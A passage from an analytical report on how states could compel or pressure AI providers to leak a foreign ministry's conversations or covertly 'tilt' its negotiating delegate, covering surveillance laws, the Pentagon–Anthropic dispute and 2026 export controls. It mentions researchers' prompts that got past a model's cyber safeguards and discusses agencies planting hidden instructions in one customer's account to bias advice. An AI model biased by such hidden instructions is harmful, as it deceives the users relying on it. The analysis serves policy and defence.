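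The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill, according to the text published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. On 22 October he used the Act to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

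Another lapse of the Act would probably do little to protect a buyer. The Act lapsed for about ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it both times. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but they can arguably still place priority orders under old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. One shields companies from damages for complying with an order, so a foreign customer harmed by that compliance would struggle to win compensation in an American court.

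### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's threat came out of a contract dispute over how the American military could use Claude, which did not involve foreign customers. The threat is still the best public evidence of how the US government treats an AI provider that refuses a demand.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The contract included Anthropic's two restrictions, which the Pentagon had originally accepted. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

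Anthropic refused. The Pentagon had threatened to force the company to supply Claude, but it began to remove Claude instead. Trump and Hegseth announced the decision on social media on 27 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Rozenshtein had already noted the contradiction between calling a company a supply chain risk and claiming that national defence depends on it.

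The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. In California, a district court set aside the parallel designation on 27 August. The statute at issue there defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither.

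On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in that case also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

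The Pentagon's ban therefore stands, but it does not cover the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering its options, including further review. In October the Computer & Communications Industry Association criticised the decision for creating uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

Foreign buyers can apply the court's reasoning to American suppliers. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department needed. According to National Law Review, the ruling could cover any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. A foreign ministry that rents a delegate faces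 both risks. Unlike the Pentagon, it also has to worry that a foreign government will give the supplier orders.

### British and Australian notices

Few states will buy a frontier delegate from a British or Australian firm, but both countries claim power over foreign companies that serve users on their territory. Their laws are also more explicit than American laws about the government's power to make companies change their products.

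Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. This requires the operator to build and maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied. The Act may well cover a hosted delegate, because it defines operators and communications broadly and counts messages between a person and a machine as communications. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The operator can ask for a review but must not reveal that the notice exists.

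In early 2025, according to press reports, Apple received a notice of this kind requiring it to provide access to the encrypted cloud backups of users anywhere in the world, which Apple could not read. In February Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain instead of building a way around it. It also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the press reported a new notice limited to British users.

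If those reports are right, foreign users owed their protection largely to pressure from Washington. The island state could not count on such a powerful ally. Apple's response also hurt its British users, who lost a security feature because the company would not weaken it. A provider that refuses to tilt a delegate might likewise withdraw it, and the ministry would then lose its source of honest advice.

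Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 created two kinds of compulsory notice. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already give, while a technical capability notice requires it to build something new. The Act covers almost anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, or who provides software for such a service. The help that agencies can ask for includes modifying a service, substituting one service for another and concealing that any of this was done. As written, this list comes closer to covering the tilting of a delegate than any of the American powers. But the item on concealment excludes false statements and dishonest conduct, and it would be hard to tilt a delegate without either.

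The Act also bars agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness", defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The bar would probably cover a tilt trained into a model that every customer uses, but it might not cover a hidden instruction added to one ministry's account, although the Act also forbids changes that would endanger other people's information. The bar therefore protects least against a tilt aimed at a single customer, which is also the kind that takes the least work to add.

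Australian agencies can use the compulsory notices to enforce the law against serious crime and to safeguard national security. The country's foreign intelligence service, which has the most obvious interest in a foreign negotiation, can make only voluntary requests, but it can make them in the interests of foreign relations or national economic well-being.

### The powers compared

| Power | Disclosure | Technical help | Alteration | Secrecy | Review | Protection for a foreign ministry |
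|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Section 702 (US) | Yes | Yes, to collect communications | No express power | Secret | Court reviews the programme yearly; the company can challenge a directive | None; foreign governments are lawful targets |
| All Writs Act (US) | In support of another court order | Yes, within limits | Disputed in the iPhone cases | A court can seal the order | A judge issues it; the company can appeal | None specific |
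| Defense Production Act (US) | Yes, mainly about the company itself | Yes, for services it already sells | Disputed | Not by default; contracts can be classified | Courts, if the company sues | None specific |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | Through a separate warrant | Yes | Yes, to make surveillance possible | Secret | Judicial commissioner approves; the company can seek a review | Notice must be proportionate |
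| Assistance and capability notices (Australia) | Technical information; messages need a separate warrant | Yes | Yes, with exclusions | Secret | No judge approves in advance; the company can have a capability notice assessed | Bar on systemic weakness |

Under all five powers, the company is the only party outside government that is sure to know about the order, so the customer's protection depends on the company's willingness to object. The company may have little reason to object to an order to disclose information. FISA, for example, protects it from lawsuits if it complies with a directive.

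### From access to tilt

These laws let a government compel a company to open its servers, but their wording does not support compelling the company to do whatever else the government wants with them. A Section 702 directive covers the help an agency needs to acquire communications, and the Act requires that help to interfere as little as possible with the customer's service. Having a delegate tell a ministry that its counterparty will pay no more than $45 million would damage the service without acquiring any communications. The British notices have a similar limit because they exist to make warrants work, and the warrants are for obtaining information.

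A government lawyer could try to get around this by describing the tilt as help with intelligence collection. Tilted advice might draw out information, for instance if the delegate pressed officials to explain why they had rejected a low offer. A secret court that heard only from the government and a reluctant company might accept this stretched argument more readily than a public court would. Australia's list of permitted help would give the lawyer more possible grounds. China's National Intelligence Law imposes a general duty to support intelligence work, so there is less to argue about.

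Access to a provider's systems can also make a tilt easier without authorising it. An agency that is connected to those systems to copy messages has learned how they work and may know which account belongs to the ministry. It could then try to insert a hidden instruction itself, using whatever powers it has for covert operations abroad. The provider would not have agreed to this and might not notice. Compulsion law gives a buyer incomplete protection because it limits what a government can demand of a company, but only partly limits what the government's agencies can do on their own.

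Tilting a delegate usefully also takes more ongoing work than copying its conversations. Someone has to decide what the delegate should say, follow the talks, and adjust its instructions when the other side makes a new offer.

In the United States, compelling a provider to leak information is therefore lawful and fairly routine, at least for hosted delegates. None of the three countries has a clear legal basis for compelling a tilt, so the home state would probably need the provider's consent to get one.

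### Threats that take the place of orders

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. He quoted Baker's observation that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. Legal uncertainty helps the government. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court would uphold an order, and that obeying it would cost $400 million. The threat has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company would do better to agree to any request that costs less.

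The events of 2026 give Baker's argument mixed support. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. They may have felt pressured, or they may have wanted the contracts and had no objection to the terms. Anthropic refused despite an explicit threat. It lost its Pentagon business, but the D.C. Circuit noted reports that its value had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller company that relied on government contracts might not have survived a similar ban.

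Hegseth could also defend his demand in public, because he was asking for the military to be free to use a product in any lawful way. A demand to tilt a foreign ministry's delegate would be harder to defend, and the company could threaten to reveal it. If the company agreed and the tilt later came out, it could lose foreign customers everywhere. By the arithmetic above, that loss could easily exceed $100 million, and the company should refuse. A request to keep one customer's conversations for longer, or not to contest a doubtful directive, would cost the company very little, so Baker's point applies more to leaks than to tilts.

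A company that complies with an unwritten request also leaves less evidence than one that obeys an order. Apple's notice became public through press reports and a tribunal case, and Anthropic's dispute became public through the company's refusal and two lawsuits. If a provider quietly agrees to an unwritten request, there is no order for a judge to review or for a buyer's lawyers to find.

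## Duties to cooperate with intelligence services

Some states legally require firms and citizens to help the intelligence services. This is a general duty that exists before any official makes a specific request.

A standing duty to cooperate leaves less evidence for a customer to find than an order does. A Section 702 directive in the United States is a document that a company can show its lawyers and contest in court. Under a standing duty, an intelligence officer could visit the provider of the island state's delegate and ask for the ministry's conversations. The officer might not need a warrant, because the statute already obliges the firm to help. The statute might not limit what he can ask for, or for how long. If he asks in person, there may be no written record of the request.

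### China's National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is China's first public statute on its intelligence agencies. The legislature amended it in 2018 without changing the articles relevant here. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated its translation in March 2026, and that translation still follows the 2018 version.

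Article 7 places a general duty on every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. The state promises to protect those who help. A May 2017 draft had listed who owed the duty, including enterprises, political parties and the armed forces. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) thinks the drafters replaced the list with the word "organisations" so that no type of body could fall outside the duty.

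Article 8, the main safeguard, requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 bars officers from exceeding their powers or disclosing trade secrets. A firm that thinks an officer has broken these rules can complain under Article 27 to "the relevant authorities", which must investigate and report back, but the law does not mention a court.

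Article 14 lets agencies doing lawful intelligence work ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "ask" can mean either "request" or "require", and translators differ. The article does not specify what form the demand should take, who must approve it or when it ends. The neighbouring articles put more conditions on what officers do themselves than Article 14 puts on the help they seek from others. Under the Chinese text of Article 15, agencies must pass "strict approval procedures" before they use technical surveillance, and under Article 16 officers need approval and identification before they enter restricted premises or take records.

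Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases, for anyone who obstructs intelligence work. It is unclear whether merely declining to help counts as obstruction. Article 29 applies the same penalties to anyone who leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work, so a provider that warned a foreign ministry about a demand would face a clearer risk of punishment than one that refused the demand.

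The law also offers rewards. Article 9 provides for commendations, and Article 12 lets agencies set up cooperative relationships with firms and entrust work to them. Under Article 25, the state compensates those who lose property because they helped. A provider that lost foreign customers after a leak might try to claim this compensation.

### Two readings of the duty

On the broad reading, the law can make any Chinese firm collect intelligence abroad. Soon after it passed, Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* that it moved citizens' obligations from defence to offence. Article 10 supports his argument by letting the intelligence agencies work both inside and outside China. So does Article 2, which makes informing major national decisions one of the purposes of intelligence work. Knowing a foreign state's negotiating limits in talks with Beijing would help with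 such a decision. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service also notes in *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* that the agencies serve the state's economic and social interests, which could include a fishing agreement.

The duty may also apply to Chinese firms overseas. Carlsson finds nothing in the law to stop it from covering a whole corporate group, so a Chinese parent could instruct its foreign subsidiary to cooperate. The duty also covers a foreign company's branch in China, but not its parent abroad. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese security laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist. A ministry that rents an American delegate should therefore also ask where the provider's engineers live.

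The narrow reading owes much to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In May 2018 the company gave American regulators a 37-page opinion by Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. According to Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor (a hidden route into a system), and that agencies cannot make a firm act against its legitimate interests. It also argued that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad fall outside the law's territorial reach, and that Chinese law limits assistance with counter-espionage and counter-terrorism to specific purposes. China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, similarly said that Beijing asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad.

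Some scholars with no stake in Huawei also read the law narrowly. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to require active spying. He pointed out that the law punishes obstruction, not a failure to help, and that Article 11 describes the intelligence to be gathered as information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security or interests. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave American regulators a statement that largely supported Huawei, according to a blog post by legal scholar Donald Clarke, quoted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*.

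Both readings leave a hosted delegate exposed to leaks. The provider already has records of a ministry's conversations, and Article 16 lets officers take them even without relying on Article 14. The only defence in the text is that fishing limits have nothing to do with acts that endanger China, and the word "interests" is vague enough to defeat it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has told users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to withhold data stored there.

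The narrow reading of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law is more persuasive when applied to an order to tilt a delegate. The article concerns intelligence work, so a Chinese provider could argue, much as an American one could, that the duty to cooperate does not cover giving a customer bad advice. However, the Chinese provider would have difficulty finding an independent body to hear that argument.

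### Whether a firm could refuse

Clarke, who teaches at George Washington University, thinks Huawei's lawyers answered the wrong question. In Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he said that Chinese courts are "an arm of the state" rather than a check on it. On this view, a firm might be right about the statute and still have to comply. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang anonymously that no company had brought such a case and that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that the lack of published precedent was normal because such cases were rare.

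The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, agreed with Clarke when it formally designated Huawei a security threat in 2020. It cited both the duties in Chinese law and the Chinese government's general failure to follow the law (FCC 2020). Carlsson similarly attributes the difficulty of refusing to cooperate to power relations and custom, not to any statute, and doubts that the law changed much in practice for Chinese citizens.

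To support its case, Huawei cited the London law firm Clifford Chance's review of the opinion. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, a hostile account from a Czech research group, reports that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also notes that one of the opinion's two Chinese writers belonged to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk losing their licences or going to prison. This makes the opinion weak evidence of what Huawei could do if an agency insisted, though it may still be correct.

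The American company Yahoo has faced demands for user data in both China and the United States. Its Chinese business gave the authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2007 Yahoo challenged American demands for its users' communications in the secret US surveillance court. It lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The challenge did not protect the users, but it forced the government to state its legal grounds to judges, and in 2014 officials released much of the record. No comparable record exists of Yahoo's dealings with the Chinese police.

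If the wording of Article 7 matters as little as Clarke argues, the article is weak proof of the danger, since repealing it would not make a Chinese delegate safer and a rival state with no such article could be equally dangerous. Sinopsis concedes that governments find it easier to cite a statute than to explain Chinese politics or reveal classified incidents. It is more useful for a buyer to know whether firms in a country have refused such demands, whether a judge heard their case, and what happened to them afterwards. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request from Beijing, except by leaving the country.

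The 2005 Company Law requires firms in China to have a Communist Party organisation, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019). In companies owned by the central government, this organisation has considerable say over major decisions and the choice of directors. The rules that give it this power do not apply to Huawei, but Huawei keeps its Party organisation's activities confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what influence it has.

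### Chinese rules on what models may produce

China requires AI developers to shape their models' replies for political reasons. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that endangers national security and interests, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it and correct the model, including by further training. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

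In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Developers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a developer cannot pass by making it silent on politics. The developer also has to show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable.

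Article 2 limits these measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts firms and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese company that built a delegate solely for foreign ministries would therefore not have to register it under the measures or put it through these tests.

In practice the rules may still affect foreign customers, because training a large model is expensive and a developer has good reason to sell the same model at home and abroad. Some Chinese services filter replies with separate software. A foreign buyer can avoid the filter by running the weights itself, but it cannot avoid what the developer trained into the model. The island state would probably never notice the effects of that training in a negotiation over tuna with a European country. A government using the same delegate to discuss sovereignty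 in the South China Sea might find that the delegate describes China's claims in Beijing's preferred terms.

The measures are public, they apply to all providers of services to the public, and anyone can test for many of their effects. They do not authorise a secret tilt against one ministry, but they give Chinese regulators and developers years of practice in specifying what a model should say and checking that it does. American agencies have no equivalent system. If Beijing wanted exported delegates to lean generally towards its position, it could extend existing rules.

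### Russia and Britain

Russian law is more specific than Chinese law about the help that firms owe. Article 15 of the 1995 law on the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, obliges enterprises and other organisations to assist the FSB in its duties. If the FSB demands it, communications providers must also add equipment and software to their systems and create any other conditions its technical operations need. A provider could argue that a negotiating delegate is not a communications service. If a Russian court disagreed, the duty to add software would come closer to covering a tilt than anything in China's intelligence law, although this duty too is tied to the security agency's own operations.

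The European Court of Human Rights examined a duty of this kind for telephone companies in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law required the security services to get a judge's permission before intercepting calls. But the companies had to install equipment that gave the services direct access, and officers did not have to show the permission to the company or anyone else. The court found that this made the system especially open to abuse. A company in that position cannot warn a customer about a particular interception because it does not know about it.

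Firms can contest Russian demands in court, but they are unlikely to win. In 2017 the FSB told the messaging company Telegram to hand over keys for decrypting users' messages. Telegram refused, was fined, and lost its challenge in the Supreme Court. Regulators then blocked the service in Russia from 2018 to 2020, with limited success. Telegram could hold out because its managers and most of its users were outside Russia. A Russian AI developer with servers in Moscow would find that much harder.

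Britain had its own open-ended power in section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which allowed a minister to give telecoms companies secret directions "of a general character" in the interests of national security or of relations with foreign governments. Security agencies used such directions to collect communications records in bulk. The companies knew about the directions they received, but their customers had no way to find out for more than a decade, until the government admitted the practice in November 2015. A tribunal later held that the practice had breached the right to privacy until that admission. Parliament has since replaced the power with the Investigatory Powers Act.

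### Help without a legal duty

Governments have often obtained leaks from telecoms companies that were not legally required to help. Herbert Yardley's bureau could decode Japan's messages in 1921 only because American cable companies gave it copies. The companies later became more reluctant, and by the end of the decade the bureau was running short of messages to read.

The US Army revived the arrangement in August 1945, when it asked Western Union, RCA and ITT for copies of international telegrams. It mainly wanted foreign governments' coded messages. The companies' lawyers warned that this could be illegal. Their executives agreed anyway, saying they did so out of patriotism, but asked for assurances that they would not be prosecuted. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, gave those assurances in 1947. The programme, called SHAMROCK, ran until 1975. By the end, analysts at the National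 Security Agency (NSA) were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to review, according to the Senate's Church Committee, which exposed the programme.

Payment can make such help routine. The *New York Times* reported in 2013 that the CIA was paying AT&T more than $10 million a year, under a voluntary contract, to search its call records for overseas investigations. In Germany, the foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed an agreement in 2004 to tap foreign traffic crossing Deutsche Telekom's network in Frankfurt, for a reported €6,500 a month, and passed part of the material to the NSA. Deutsche Telekom wanted legal cover more than money, and got a reassuring letter from the Chancellery first. The people whose traffic was tapped did not know about the agreement, and their governments had no dispute with Germany.

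AT&T's relationship with the NSA shows how much a company's willingness can add to a legal order. In documents that the *New York Times* and ProPublica published in 2015, the NSA praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help" and reminded staff visiting its sites to be polite because the relationship was a partnership. The agency spent $188.9 million on the programme in 2011. Under it, AT&T helped carry out a secret court order to wiretap all internet traffic at the United Nations headquarters, which was its customer. The order made the wiretap legal, but the NSA still needed the company's engineers to make it work. A foreign ministry that rents a delegate is in much the same position as the UN delegations whose traffic AT&T carried.

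A firm may need no persuading to cooperate if it employs people who already work with the state. Russian law lets the FSB second serving officers to companies if the management agrees. In the United States, where such links are more open, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024. A year later the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's chief technology officer. None of these people is known to have exposed a customer, and companies also hire former officials for good reasons, such as protecting their systems from foreign spies. The risk for a foreign buyer is that a sympathetic person at the company will receive a government request before its lawyers do.

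These telecoms cases all concern leaks. The companies copied or diverted messages without altering them, and their customers' service continued as before. Patriotic executives who were happy to copy a foreign minister's telegram might still have refused to rewrite it. The cases therefore show that a provider may leak without being compelled, but they are weak evidence of whether it would agree to tilt a delegate.

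### When a firm is free to decline

A company with no legal duty to help may still be unable to refuse safely. One way to judge this is to compare its position after refusing with its position if nobody had asked. AT&T would have been free to turn down the CIA's contract if it stood to lose only the fee and not its other government business. A company that would lose contracts it already holds, or a licence it needs, is facing a threat, even if the official who asks never mentions them.

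Joseph Nacchio, who ran the American telecoms company Qwest, said that the NSA asked Qwest for help in February 2001, that he refused because he thought the request illegal, and that the government then denied the company lucrative contracts. He had a strong motive to say so, since he was defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. He never proved that the government had retaliated. But press reports in 2006 had separately named Qwest as the one large company that declined to give the NSA its customers' call records after the September 11 attacks. Qwest survived the refusal, and its competitors spent years fighting lawsuits until Congress gave them immunity in 2008.

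By the same test, a Chinese AI provider is less free to refuse than Qwest was. It needs regulators' approval to offer a chatbot in its home market, and they can ask it to change the model or suspend the service. There is no public evidence that Beijing has used this approval requirement to obtain help against a foreign customer. American developers are freer to refuse, as Anthropic showed when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but less so if they need government permission to release or export their best models. Even a large company that earns only 2 per cent of its revenue from government contracts may need a single export licence to sell abroad at all.

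Before signing, a buyer can look up the provider's government contracts, its pending permits and the backgrounds of its directors. The buyer cannot easily learn which employees have security clearances or what they have agreed to. The public found out about the NSA's equipment in an AT&T building in San Francisco because a technician, Mark Klein, had worked on the cables that fed it. Klein was not cleared to enter the room that held the equipment. He retired in 2004 and took his documents to the press and a civil liberties group over the next two years. By then the equipment had been running for about three years.

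## Export controls as leverage over AI providers and their customers

Export control law lets officials send a provider a letter that immediately bars it from serving foreign customers. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

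Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

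The government's stated concern was cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, but the company refused.

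In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which uncovered minor flaws that other public models could find without any such method. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

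Anthropic's later tests supported its objection. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the company improved them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked officials to lift the restrictions. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic only months earlier, but a foreign customer would have lost the models whatever the motive.

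On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, issuing a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

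By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers on hand during the tests. It also agreed to tell the officials about serious misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government testing and research. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Customers had no advance notice of these decisions or say in them.

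### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a given export now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It can send them without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

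They also need the agreement of only one department. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, July 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. An allied government could therefore lose a delegate before its usual contacts at the State Department heard of the decision.

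*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when someone might divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is unclear why a rule about those countries would justify a ban on every foreigner, including Canadians. Four House members, two from each party, also asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the Act requires for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

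Both grounds require an export, which ordinarily means sending a controlled item out of the country. The regulations also cover a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States and counts as an export to that person's home country. A release generally means revealing the technology itself, for example by handing over source code.

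A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The department also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, which favours Anthropic's customers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

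The department could reply that access gradually gives the technology away. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

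In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal case plausible but thinks it depends on what the department is controlling. Model weights fit the law best, but Anthropic's stay on its servers when a customer uses the model online. The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking tools. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

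These distinctions affect how well the law protects a negotiating delegate. A control on dangerous answers would not affect the island state's delegate, because advice about tuna prices does not help anyone build a controlled item, but a control on weights might. Suppose the ministry persuades an American provider to install a closed model on the ministry's own machines to prevent leaks. The provider would have to send the weights abroad, which is much more clearly an export than answering a question. The ministry's precaution would therefore give the home state a stronger legal basis for blocking the next version. The regulations exclude published software, so they should not cover an open-weight model the ministry has already downloaded.

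On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, so a plaintiff has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A ministry that lost its delegate in the last week of talks would not have time to prove either.

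### Rules and bills since June

The order quickly affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI said it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved, following a request from the administration (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The June executive order had described government review before release as voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid that review. A provider that hears this may drop a customer before it receives a letter.

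In November the bureau issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. A company now needs a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under American arms embargoes, access to computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

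The bureau had previously advised that export controls do not apply to the service of providing computing power, as WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau has now made a large exception to that advice, which critics of the June order relied on. But the exception concerns the use of chips and doesn't settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

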